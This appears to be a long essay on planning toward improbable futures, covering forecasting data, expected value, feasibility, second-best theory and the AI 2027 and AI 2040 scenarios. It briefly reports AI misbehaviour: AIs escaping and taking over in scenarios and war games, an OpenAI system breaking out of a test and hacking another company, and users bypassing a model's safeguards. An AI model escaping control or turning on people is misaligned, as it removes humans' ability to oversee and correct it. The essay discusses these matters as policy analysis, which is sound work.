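All of this arithmetic needs a starting figure, and people's estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on how someone asks for them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022 and also surveyed the public. In the report introduced by *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 912 college graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of probabilities written as odds, including the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median dropped from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

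The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered. Asking for a percentage encourages people to give a whole number between 1 and 99, and showing them a list that includes a newborn's 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president encourages them to give a tiny one. The follow-up also doesn't show that experienced forecasters would be so easily swayed, but most members of the public evidently had no settled figure in mind.

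The same could be true of the teacher. If the retired baker says "2%" when she asks for a percentage and "one in a thousand" when she asks for odds, his answers differ by a factor of 20, which is much larger than any revision her story could justify. Multiplying either figure by 1.5 won't help until she knows which is closer to the truth. Counting actual cases would be better, for example by asking how many of the people he trained opened a shop within two years.

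The tournament also provides a record of events that happened after forecasters had given them low probabilities. It had 169 participants, some of them experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters", who had done unusually well at earlier predictions. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

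| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have given them about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all happening. They weren't independent, because language models' faster-than-expected improvement affected all four. Treating them as independent would repeat the mistake that Yudkowsky found in Silver's stages. A forecaster who learned that AI had beaten her expectations on three of the tests should have given the olympiad a much better chance than 2.3%.

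The forecasters were too cautious about some things and too optimistic about others. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 320,000 and 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the total was about 10,000. So a planner can't correct for excessive caution by raising all her low estimates. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

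The record also doesn't show whom to trust about remote possibilities. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of risks by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, hardly changed either group's mind. Tetlock and his colleagues, who developed the training that superforecasters use, concede in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that it is unclear how much their methods improve estimates of rare, high-impact events.

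Combining forecasts did help, as the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The teacher would therefore do better to ask five bakers than one, but she will find it hard to check how accurate any of their probabilities are. If a forecaster gives fifty events a 2% chance each, one should happen on average. If the true chance is 4%, two should happen on average, and luck could easily account for the difference.

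## When is an unlikely future worth aiming at?

A low probability doesn't rule out a target, because what matters is how much an action would change that probability. Someone might be able to triple the chance of an unlikely future but have no effect on a likely one. However, people can seldom tell a 2% chance from a 4% chance, and that difference may decide whether a target is worth pursuing.

The earlier table of four futures had only one column of probabilities, which isn't enough to decide whether to work on D, the excellent future with a 1% chance. Suppose a planner has time for one of two projects. The first raises D's chance to 3% and lowers the chances of the other futures in proportion to their probabilities. The second leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the value of A, the most likely future, from 20 to 22.

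| Future | Carry on | Work on D | Improve A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% × 20 | 58.8% × 20 | 60% × 22 |
| B | 30% × 40 | 29.4% × 40 | 30% × 40 |
| C | 9% × 10 | 8.8% × 10 | 9% × 10 |
| D | 1% × 100 | 3% × 100 | 1% × 100 |
| Expected value | 25.9 | 27.4 | 27.1 |

Working on D gains 1.5 points and improving A gains 1.2, so she should work on D, even though D probably still won't happen. The gain from working on D is the increase in its probability multiplied by how much better it is than the futures it replaces, which are worth about 25 on average: 0.02 × (100 − 25) = 1.5.

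Now suppose she was too optimistic, and the same work would raise D's chance from 0.1% to 0.3%. She would still be tripling it, but she would gain only 0.15 points, an eighth of what she would gain from improving A.

Her work on D has to add about 1.6 percentage points to D's chance (1.2 divided by 75) to match the gain from A. If it raised D's chance to 2.5% instead of 3%, A would be the better choice, and few forecasters could tell those two figures apart. The gain from A is much less sensitive to such errors. If A's chance were 50% instead of 60%, improving A would still gain 1 point, compared with 1.2.

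The gain also depends on which futures D replaces. If the extra two points all came from B, which is worth 40, the gain would fall to 1.2 and the projects would tie. The schoolteacher could be in this position if planning a bakery took up the evenings she would otherwise spend working to become head of department.

The break-even figure at least makes her question easier, because she doesn't need D's exact probability if she can tell whether her work could plausibly add 1.6 points. If D were worth 200 instead of 100, 0.7 points would be enough.

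When a target depends on two things, the teacher also has to choose which one to work on. *Good v. Optimal Futures*, a post about humanity's long-term prospects, treats the chance of an extremely good future as the chance that humanity survives the coming dangers multiplied by the chance that it then chooses well. If both are equally easy to change, it is better to work on the less likely one. Say the teacher has an 80% chance of passing her course and then a 10% chance of raising the money, or 8% overall. Adding five percentage points to her chance of passing brings the total to 8.5%, while adding five to her chance of raising the money brings it to 12%. But the less likely step may be unlikely because it is hard to change, which the post suggests may be true of humanity choosing well.

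Some people accept all this and still dislike plans that will probably fail. *On expected utility, part 2* tries to persuade them in small steps. Suppose you would rather flip a coin to save five people than save one for certain, and would rather flip a coin to save 15 than save five for certain. Then you should also prefer a 25% chance of saving 15 to saving one for certain, since you could get there by making the two trades in a row. Someone could keep tripling the number saved and halving the chance until she had a 1 in 1,024 chance of saving about 98,000 people, and many would want to stop well before that. For a bakery, unlike a series of coin flips, nobody can guarantee that the chance of success really is 1 in 1,024.

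### How likely is it, and how likely is it if we try?

The planner needed two probabilities for D, one for carrying on as before and one for working towards it. As with the Moon landing, anyone forecasting their own goal has to say which actions they are assuming. The blogger Lydia Nottingham, in a post since replaced by another, argued that every forecast should come with a plan. Someone who dislikes the probability under their present plan will look for a better plan, and the probability will change. If they say there is a 60% chance of something they care about and could influence, they are also saying they are content to leave it at 60%.

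Nottingham went further and suggested that anyone who can predict an event confidently should understand it well enough to change it. A reader replied with the counterexample of sunrise, which people can predict confidently but can't change. Attaching a plan makes a difference only if a plan could affect the outcome.

Political philosophers draw a similar distinction when they debate whether a reform is feasible. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) proposed two tests. The first rules out anything that conflicts with a hard constraint, such as logic or the laws of nature. The second compares proposals by their chances of success under softer constraints, such as the economy, institutions and culture. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) quotes the second test as concerning how probable it is that someone will bring about an outcome "given that he or she tries".

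Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turned this into a formula:

feasibility of an outcome = P(outcome given the best available action)

How hard an action is doesn't affect how feasible it is. A man who stages his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage may need all his time and money, but he can do it. Putting everything on black at a casino is easy, but it has slightly less than an even chance of doubling the money. The agent's own willingness doesn't count either, because Lawford-Smith doesn't want people to escape an obligation by being unlikely to meet it. Other people's willingness does count. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave the country, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because he would have to let them leave.

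By this measure, the bakery's feasibility for the teacher is the 10% chance she would have if she made a serious effort. Her brother's reluctance to lend her money lowers the figure, but her own reluctance to get up at four in the morning doesn't.

Lawford-Smith thinks a goal with low feasibility can still be worth pursuing if it would be good enough, but a goal with zero feasibility never is. She also separates feasibility from the question of what someone should do. That separation matters most for people who don't finish things. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined a Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept an invitation to review a book and write the review, but who would never write it if he accepted. They concluded that he ought not to accept. Others reply that he should accept and write the review, because he is able to.

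Suppose the teacher has a 30% chance of keeping up the effort once she signs up for the evening course. Her chance of owning a bakery is then 0.1% if she does nothing, about 3% if she signs up, and 10% if she signs up and sticks to it. The 3% figure is the right one for deciding whether to sign up, because signing up is the only thing she can do today. She can use the 10% figure to estimate how much she would gain from anything that helped her persist, such as taking the course with a friend.

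Goals can also be feasible separately but not together. The teacher might manage a bakery, a second child or a four-day week, but not all three. Hamlin wants assessments of feasibility to take this into account. In *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, Silva (2019) would judge each goal alone first and check the combinations only when deciding what to do. Otherwise, he says, he would have to check that he could also make every other dish he likes before calling it feasible to bake a chocolate cake on Sunday. The order hardly matters for a planner, as long as she checks the combinations before she decides.

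### Ideals that nobody expects to reach

An ideal can be correct even if nobody will ever live up to it. In *Utopophobia*, Estlund (2014) imagines a critic objecting to a theory of justice because people will never behave that way, and replies, "I never said they would." He gives the example of dancing like a chicken during a lecture, which he could easily do but almost certainly won't. So even when people almost certainly won't do something, they may still be able to do it, and they may still be required to.

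Estlund applies this even to people who can't bring themselves to do what is right. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), Bill is too selfish to stop dumping his rubbish by the roadside. His selfishness doesn't excuse him, and Estlund argues that it still wouldn't if everyone else were just as selfish. *The Relevance of Human Nature* (2015) argues that this objection fails, but in a way that suggests another way to argue for his conclusion.

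It doesn't follow that a planner should aim at such an ideal. Estlund distinguishes principles from proposals, using Joseph Carens's imagined economy in which everyone works to earn as much as possible, knowing that taxes will then equalize all incomes. A society might be obliged to set up this system and comply with it. But if people won't comply, setting it up could be a disaster, so it would be a bad proposal even if the principle were sound. Estlund accepts that likelihood matters when choosing practical goals, and that pursuing something unattainable can be "wasteful or even disastrous". He repeats in *Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund, 2020) that he isn't defending practical proposals.

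His argument therefore answers one bad objection to an unlikely target, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to pursue it. The teacher may be right that running a bakery would be the best life for her, and that idea may help her see what she dislikes about her present life. Whether to spend ten years on it depends on what her efforts would change and on how well she can judge a life so unlike her own (Gaus's worry about distant ideals).

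### What a failed attempt leaves behind

If D's chance rises to 3%, the attempt still fails 97% of the time, so the planner needs to know what failure would be like. The earlier calculation assumed that failing would leave her no better or worse off than not trying. If it leaves her 0.3 points worse off, the gain from working on D falls to 1.2, the same as improving A. If it leaves her about 1.5 points worse off, the gain disappears. But if it leaves her one point better off, the gain rises to almost 2.5.

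When success is unlikely, then, a small change in what you would have left after failing can matter as much as what you would gain by succeeding. The teacher who takes the course, saves money and then gives up still has the skill and the savings, but if she has also signed a five-year lease, she may have to keep paying rent on an empty shop.

Some targets are worth pursuing even if we only partly reach them. Lovins wanted the United States to take the soft energy path, and by taking perhaps half of it, the country still used far less energy than officials had forecast. Other targets, such as building a bridge, are worth little unless they are completed. Some plans, if left half-finished, leave people worse off than if nobody had started.

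The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave a general reason for this in 1956, in their theory of the second best. If the best possible outcome requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, meeting as many of the others as possible can make things worse.

For example, suppose a region has one cement company. Each tonne costs $20 to make and does $50 of damage to people living nearby, which the company doesn't pay for. Buyers would pay $99 for the first tonne and a dollar less for each further tonne. The company makes the most profit by charging $60 and selling 40 tonnes. Ideally, competition would prevent overcharging, and a pollution tax of $50 a tonne would make the price cover the damage. The table shows the cement's value to buyers minus the cost of making it and the damage it does.

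| | No pollution tax | Pollution tax |
|---|---|---|
| One company | $400 | $338 |
| Competition | −$800 | $450 |

It is best to both tax the company and break it up. But if the government won't pass the tax, breaking up the company cuts the price to $20 and doubles sales to 80 tonnes. The pollution damage then outweighs the benefit, because the high price had been holding pollution down. The tax alone is also slightly harmful. The ideal price is $70, which covers both the production cost and the pollution damage, but a taxed company with no competitors would raise its price from $60 to $85 and sell too little.

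The order of the steps therefore matters if the plan might stop after the first one. Introducing the tax first risks losing about $62 for a chance to gain $50, so it is worthwhile if the second step has at least a 56% chance of following. Introducing competition first risks losing $1,200 for the same $50, so it needs a 96% chance. A backchainer who has found both steps should consider which would be better to have taken if the other never follows.

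Economists disagree about how far to take this. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when the ideal is out of reach, meeting its conditions one at a time can still be the best policy under quite general circumstances. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disagreed, arguing that the effect of any one policy depends on the context. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* criticizes the theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes". The theory does mean that nobody can assume an arrangement is better because it looks more like the ideal. But it doesn't show that partial improvements usually do harm, and governments seldom have figures as neat as those in the cement table.

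In Estlund's political example, people who thought less about their own interests might do best without some of the institutions that compensate victims of injustice, because such institutions can encourage selfish thinking. But abolishing them among people as they are could be a disaster. He compares abolishing them to steak sauce, which is good to have if you are also having steak.

### Playing to one's outs

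Card players have a maxim for games they are losing, "play to your outs." An out is a card that would still let you win, and playing to it means playing as if you will draw it. Hearthstone's player guide *Midgame Week* distinguishes working towards a win from merely delaying defeat. In *Winning Games You've Lost*, Handy thinks playing to outs is partly why well-known Magic: The Gathering players seem so lucky. They have usually played so that their next card is as likely as possible to help.

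The same reasoning applies to the cards an opponent may be holding. If you can't win when your opponent has a certain spell, Cardsphere's *A Beginner's Guide to Outwitting Opponents* advises acting as if they don't have it, even when all the signs are that they do. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they have it. If they don't, attacking wins half the time and defending wins a fifth of the time, so attacking wins 10% of all games and defending wins 4%. You can ignore the games in which they have the spell, because you lose those whatever you do. You can choose to attack without believing that you will win.

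This depends on every loss being equally bad. If the teacher remortgages her house assuming a bank will lend her the rest, and the bank refuses, she ends up much worse off than if she had waited. She can't ignore the cases where her assumption is false, because what she does now affects how badly they turn out.

Yudkowsky gave a related warning in 2022. He had come to believe that superintelligent AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and he saw people respond by adopting some clever scheme and acting as if it would work, since everyone was doomed otherwise. He objected that they do this again each time they meet another unpleasant fact, saying that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. If there were a good argument for betting everything on an improbable assumption, he wrote, a person could use it only once, and people who reason this way seldom keep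 track of how many such assumptions they have made.

Five independent assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true have only a 1 in 3,125 chance of all being true. The teacher might assume that rents will fall, that the bank will lend, that her school will let her go part-time, that the café next door will close and that the landlord will allow an oven. Each assumption seems reasonable to her because the plan is hopeless without it. But the five almost certainly won't all hold, and she may have no plan for what happens instead.

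Yudkowsky thought that if humanity did survive, it would be because people had kept working on their real situation and were ready when something went unexpectedly well. At least one lucky event is much more likely than any particular one. If twenty independent things could each rescue the teacher's plan and each has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about one in three. Savings would help her use most of them, while a deposit on one shop would help with very few.

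He also suggested measuring progress in the logarithm of the odds, so that doubling the odds counts as one bit however poor they are. This may help people keep going when their chances are tiny, and it ranks projects correctly if they all start from the same odds of reaching the same target. It doesn't help in choosing between targets. Tripling D's chance counts as about 1.6 bits whether it starts at 1% or 0.1%, but the gain in expected value is ten times larger when it starts at 1%.

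Ladish replied to Yudkowsky in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he agreed with the strategy but found the talk of dying demotivating. He preferred the card player's maxim "play to your outs", and he distinguished assuming that something unlikely but comforting is true from working on something that has to go right. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and a person can work on one of them while expecting the others to fail.

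This is a real difference, because she still counts the other steps at their true probabilities. Suppose three other steps each have a 20% chance, and her work would raise the chance of a fourth from 10% to 30%. That would raise the whole plan's chance by only 0.16 percentage points. To match the 1.2 points from improving A, the target would have to be worth about 775 points instead of D's 100. Human survival might well be worth that much more than the alternatives, but a bakery probably isn't.

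Several commenters on Ladish's post thought the maxim was still dangerous. A Magic player can often work out every card that would save her, but nobody knows all the outs in life, and someone who plays to the few she has thought of may ruin others she hasn't noticed. One commenter added that if one of your outs is that things aren't as bad as you think, sensible play is nearly always better than a desperate gamble. Ladish accepted that outs are hard to find and said he didn't currently know of any for AI. He advised people in that position to spend most of their time looking for them.

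## One team, two methods: AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has tried both methods on the same subject. Its first big scenario, *AI 2027*, forecast how AI would develop. Its second, *AI 2040: Plan A*, set out what governments should do about it. Four people co-wrote both, so comparing them is an unusually direct way to see what changes when a team switches methods.

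*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left the AI company OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reported that the team expected AI to surpass human intelligence within two to three years. In the story, an invented American company uses an AI called Agent-4 to speed up its research fifty-fold, without knowing whether Agent-4 can be trusted. A Chinese rival is two months behind, so the company could lose its lead if it stops to check. In one ending, superintelligent AI wipes out humanity, and in the other, a few people gain power that nobody can take back. Kokotajlo and Lifland presented the scenario as a highly uncertain guess that they hoped would "rhyme with reality".

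*AI 2040* followed on 9 July 2026. The AI Futures Project announced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American election, and the new president offers China a deal. Both countries stop AI systems from rapidly improving themselves, open their data centres to each other's inspectors and make companies publish their research. In the mid-2030s they pause development once AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make more capable systems safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

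The team followed the order that Höjer and Mattsson recommended for transport planners, forecasting first and looking for a better future only if the forecast is bad. But *AI 2040* isn't pure backchaining, because the story starts in the present and moves forward a year at a time. The team chose the actions they thought best, then tried to predict what would follow from them.

### Who has to behave believably

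Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on both scenarios, explained the main rule of construction in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). America is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", but other countries must act as they plausibly would, including by trying to thwart America when they have reason to. Lawford-Smith's measure of feasibility likewise excludes the agent's own reluctance but includes everyone else's.

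The rule affected the plan's content. AI 2040 assumes that each country will hide as many computer chips as it can, and estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of them. It calculates that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to build a dangerously powerful AI. This is one reason the slowdown in the story lasts about a decade rather than fifty years.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends on. Power in America is divided among private companies, which own the data centres; Congress, which controls the money; the courts, which hear the lawsuits; and the Senate, which has to approve formal treaties. Friedman also doubts that *AI 2040* keeps to its own rule about other countries. In his view, it assumes that America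 can direct industry the way China does, and that China would be as open to outside auditors as America is.

He also sees a problem with the bargain itself. China would want the deal because it offers access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would be least willing to make.

Kokotajlo answered this kind of objection in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He agreed the deal was unlikely but said people often misjudge how fast politics can change. The Trump administration had opposed regulating AI, then abruptly restricted an Anthropic model over fears that users could bypass its safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies only after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union.

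He also described about 100 war games, in which people played governments, companies and AIs. Most began a few months before AI could take over AI research. In a fair number of games, America and China suddenly agreed to shut everything down, usually after an incident such as an AI escaping, and usually too late. In ten or so games, the organisers told the players at the start that both countries already wanted a deal like Plan A. Those games went much better on average.

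The games are some evidence that rivals might cooperate in a crisis, though they show only what the players found believable. They don't answer Friedman's main point, because the games that went well began with the political change already in place, as the scenario does.

Whether it is reasonable to assume that America is willing depends on who is using the plan. It is reasonable for an American president, who needs to know what would happen if the country tried. But the authors and nearly all their readers would have to bring that willingness about. When the interviewer asked which country was less likely to end up wanting a deal, Kokotajlo said he had no strong opinion but would probably say the United States. If he is right, the story assumes the agreement of the country that would be harder to persuade.

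### What writing the story can catch

In an earlier post, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project explained why it wrote a story. Scenario scrutiny means trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. The team claims that many AI policies fail this test, because the writer has to keep asking what happens next.

One example is retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI. Displaced workers have found new kinds of work after earlier inventions, but in a story where AI can do all office work, the writer has to say which jobs people retrain for, how many of those jobs there are, and how long it takes AI researchers (by then also AIs) to build robots that can do them too. Another example is the goal of beating China to human-level AI. The post quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do with a one-year lead. People who talk about winning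 seldom say whether America would sabotage China's projects, sell China the technology or just enjoy the economic growth.

The post also tells writers to ask whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that everyone in the story has already done whatever best serves their interests. A treaty that works only because nobody looks for a way to cheat would fail this test. One reader replied that leaders often act out of pride or on a whim. If so, having everyone follow their incentives could make a story less realistic.

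The best evidence for the method is a mistake the team found in its own draft. The team wanted America and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers, but then noticed that the two countries would need equipment to check on each other, and that much of it didn't exist yet. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and the discovery changed which policies they prioritise today. They worked backward here, from the deal to something that had to happen before it, even though the finished story runs forward.

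This shows that the method can find a missing step, but not how often it does or whether an ordinary list of requirements would have found the same one. The post doesn't compare policies that went through the process with policies that didn't.

The team accepts that a plan can pass the test and still not deserve support, but it's reasonable to refuse to consider plans that don't pass. For smaller policies, the post suggests a more demanding test, in which the writer starts with the future she expects and asks how much she had to change it before her policy made a difference. If she had to change it a lot, the policy probably matters only in unlikely futures.

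The post also acknowledges that writing a story can make people more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. They may become attached to one scenario, or think it more likely because they have pictured it in detail, as in the experiments on imagined events. The team's remedies are to get outside reviewers, write several scenarios and favour policies that would work in many of them.

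### What the odds measure

A story can't easily include probabilities. As the post points out, it would be awkward to write that "with 38% probability" the government nationalises AI. The odds for *AI 2040* therefore appear separately. Friedman and the 80,000 Hours interview report four figures, which measure different things.

| Figure | What it is the chance of |
|---|---|
| 3% to 15% | Plan A happens, according to individual authors |
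| 5% to 20% | Plan A "or something like it" happens |
| About 48% | The agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years, if countries make it |
| About 15% | Total catastrophe, even if Plan A happens |

The first and third rows come from Friedman's account of the authors' estimates, and the second and fourth from 80,000 Hours. The range in the second row may be higher because it includes deals that only resemble Plan A.

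By their own estimates, the authors describe a future that very probably won't happen. If the 48% is right, an author who gives Plan A a 3% chance should give about a 1.6% chance to a Plan A that lasts ten years in good condition, and an author who gives it 15% should give about 8%.

If it collapses, the plan requires the countries to destroy the data centres built since the deal began, which should put the race back roughly where it was. Kokotajlo thinks this would leave the world no worse off than having no deal, and perhaps a little better off, because researchers would have learned something in the meantime. Friedman thinks vulnerable data centres could make things worse, since each country might be tempted to strike first during a false alarm.

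Deciding whether to work on a deal depends on how much anyone could raise the chance of one, which none of the four figures measures. They do give some idea of how much an increase would help. Kokotajlo thinks that, under current conditions, AIs are more likely than not to turn on humanity. Suppose that means a 50% chance of catastrophe without Plan A and 15% with it. Each percentage point that campaigners add to the chance of Plan A would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by about a third of a point (0.01 × 35%), which would be an enormous benefit. But someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming would put both risks near zero and see mainly the plan's drawbacks.

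### How the forecasts have changed

The case for the plan therefore depends on the earlier forecast, which has since changed. In *AI 2027*, AI does most of the research by 2027. In *AI 2040*, 2027 and 2028 look much like 2026, and people still manage the AIs that write their code.

Kokotajlo expects events to move faster than this. In July 2026 he thought there was a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The deal in the story is supposed to come before that happens, but it starts in 2029, so by his own estimate there is about an even chance that it would come too late.

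He told 80,000 Hours that he would now write this part differently, with America regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. Feedback had persuaded him that this was more plausible and a better strategy, partly because America wouldn't have to wait for negotiations. This change would also partly meet Friedman's wish for the plan to begin with domestic laws and narrow agreements. Revisions to the published scenario have been smaller. Timewell (2026) found that the list of changes recorded corrections and updates to the supplements until 23 September, with no further entries by 29 October.

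Looking back at *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo thought that things were going roughly as he had expected, though governments had done a bit better than he predicted and the AIs had behaved a bit worse. Nothing in the story's version of 2026 is as bad as the real incident that July, when an OpenAI system broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo was assessing his own work, and some critics think the scenario did poorly on politics. Its most important predictions are about 2027 and later, so events so far have mostly tested the easier part of the forecast.

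### Aims and predictions in one story

Readers knew that *AI 2027* was a forecast, but with *AI 2040* they have to work out whether the authors want each event or expect it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the scenario before publication, made this his main criticism in his essay "Selective Optimism". The blogger Zvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Ngo called the scenario an optimistic forecast and found it hard to separate the aims from the details included for realism. Many other readers had the same trouble.

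The date in the title is the most striking example. In 2040, people hand the most important powers of government to AIs. Ngo would prefer a slower handover, and according to Zvi, so would the authors. Astral Codex Ten adds that superintelligence follows so soon afterwards only "for narrative flow", and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that long. A reader who remembers only the title will take away a recommendation that nobody on the team seems to endorse. Ngo suggested removing the dates for events after the deal. Zvi disagreed, because critics would then have complained that the plan had no dates.

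Kokotajlo said he felt "a bit bad" about the confusion. He explained that the scenario's main recommendations are meant as advice, and everything else is a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. A supplement on the plan's assumptions lists which parts are recommendations and which are predictions.

Even so, some details mix recommendation with prediction. In the story, the American government pays its citizens a share of the wealth that AI creates, and pays foreigners a smaller share. The authors recommend the payments and some foreign aid, but not the gap between citizens and foreigners, which they would like to see disappear in the long run. They included it because they thought a real government would probably do something like that.

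Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, went further and argued that a writer can easily design a scenario to favour a particular outcome, and that a lot of detail can make it seem more coherent than it is. The team's reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, says that writing a coherent scenario is very difficult. The team often found that an idea they liked conflicted with another part of the plan, and had to give up one or the other. They conceded Krier's point about mixing description with recommendation and wished they had done better, but considered it an unavoidable difficulty of the format. They still preferred scenarios to the usual policy paper, which in their view avoids saying anything definite about the future.

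Both sides have a point, because removing contradictions makes the plan less likely to be impossible but does little to show that it is probable. Any number of other stories are just as consistent. A similar check of the carbon removal pathways found that they were consistent but couldn't show that anyone would build the technology. Krier worries that readers will mistake consistency for probability, and the team warned about much the same thing in its own post on scenario scrutiny.

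### When many unlikely things have to go right

According to Zvi, Marius Hobbhahn, who studies deception by AI systems, first thought the plan was unrealistic because too many improbable things had to go right. Many readers probably had the same reaction. Hobbhahn later decided that this was the wrong conclusion, because the problem is so hard that even the best available plan will need a lot of luck.

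This is a good correction, because a low chance of success counts against a plan only if some alternative has a better chance. But Hobbhahn's change of mind doesn't settle whether a better alternative exists. Tyler John, who is working on the equipment for checking such a deal, had the same first reaction as Hobbhahn and still wants more nimble plans.

Kokotajlo's defence is simpler. He told Axios' *First look* (2026), in a remark that Zvi quotes, that it is still good to "recommend what would actually be good" to an audience that probably won't listen. Estlund says something similar about justice, but Kokotajlo needs more justification because he is making a practical proposal. An adviser who uses her one meeting with a minister to argue for the best policy may lose the chance to win support for the second best. The authors made some allowance for this by leaving out anything they couldn't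 imagine a government doing. They then chose what they thought best from the rest, without favouring whatever was most likely.

The defence is stronger if governments could benefit from following only part of the advice. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, thinks they could. He says that Plan A probably won't happen, but that incomplete or badly executed versions would still help, as long as countries could check on each other and see each other's research.

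The war games suggest that it matters a great deal which part they follow, because taking some of the steps can be worse than taking none, as with the cement company. In one game, the players limited how much computing power companies could use but didn't make them reveal what they were doing with it. Several years passed with little progress on safety. A new American government then lifted the limits, and AIs with goals of their own took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening about twice. He also warns that slowing down without a way to destroy new data centres could backfire, because if the deal failed, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

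### Does Plan A privilege a hypothesis?

AI 2040 picks one unlikely future out of a great many and describes it in about 90 pages. That would be privileging the hypothesis if the authors had no reason to single it out, or if they had treated their interest in it as a sign that it would happen. They avoided the second mistake by saying plainly that they don't expect Plan A and giving it low odds outside the story. Kokotajlo ended his interview by saying that he expected the real outcome to be worse.

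On the first count, they did compare it with rivals. At the point where the president has to choose, the scenario sets out five options:

- Plan A is the deal with China.
- Plan B is to slow down a little while sabotaging China's AI projects.
- Plan C is to slow down by a few months at most, so that America stays ahead.
- Plan D is to race.
- Plan S is to shut AI development down.

The authors wrote short scenarios for the alternatives and explained what might change their minds. Kokotajlo would lean towards Plan S, for example, if he came to believe that countries could keep such agreements for decades.

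The comparison isn't quite even, though, because America acts wisely in the Plan A scenario. In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, America tries to negotiate but won't let China verify American compliance, so the talks fail. Some of the difference in outcomes therefore comes from how sensibly America behaves. A fairer test would run every plan twice, once with a wise America and once with an ordinary one.

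A reader of the team's announcement noticed that none of the listed plans has the American government take over the AI companies, even though a takeover might be popular and the legal powers may already exist. Kokotajlo said there were far too many possible deals to include and that the team had chosen its favourite.

Alexander hopes readers will use Plan A as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes to ban data centres or retrain workers, readers can ask where the proposal leads and whether that is as good as Plan A. This is a useful question about a grand strategy, but it could be unfair to a modest proposal, because a politician who wants better inspections next year may be right about them without having any picture of 2040.

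Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't know whether superintelligence is close, but he suggested a way for people to cooperate without first agreeing on the forecast. Supporters and critics of a slowdown would agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25%, and take a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them happened by a certain date. Each side could accept this because each expects to be proved right. Zvi liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already carried on despite several warning signs they once said would make them stop.
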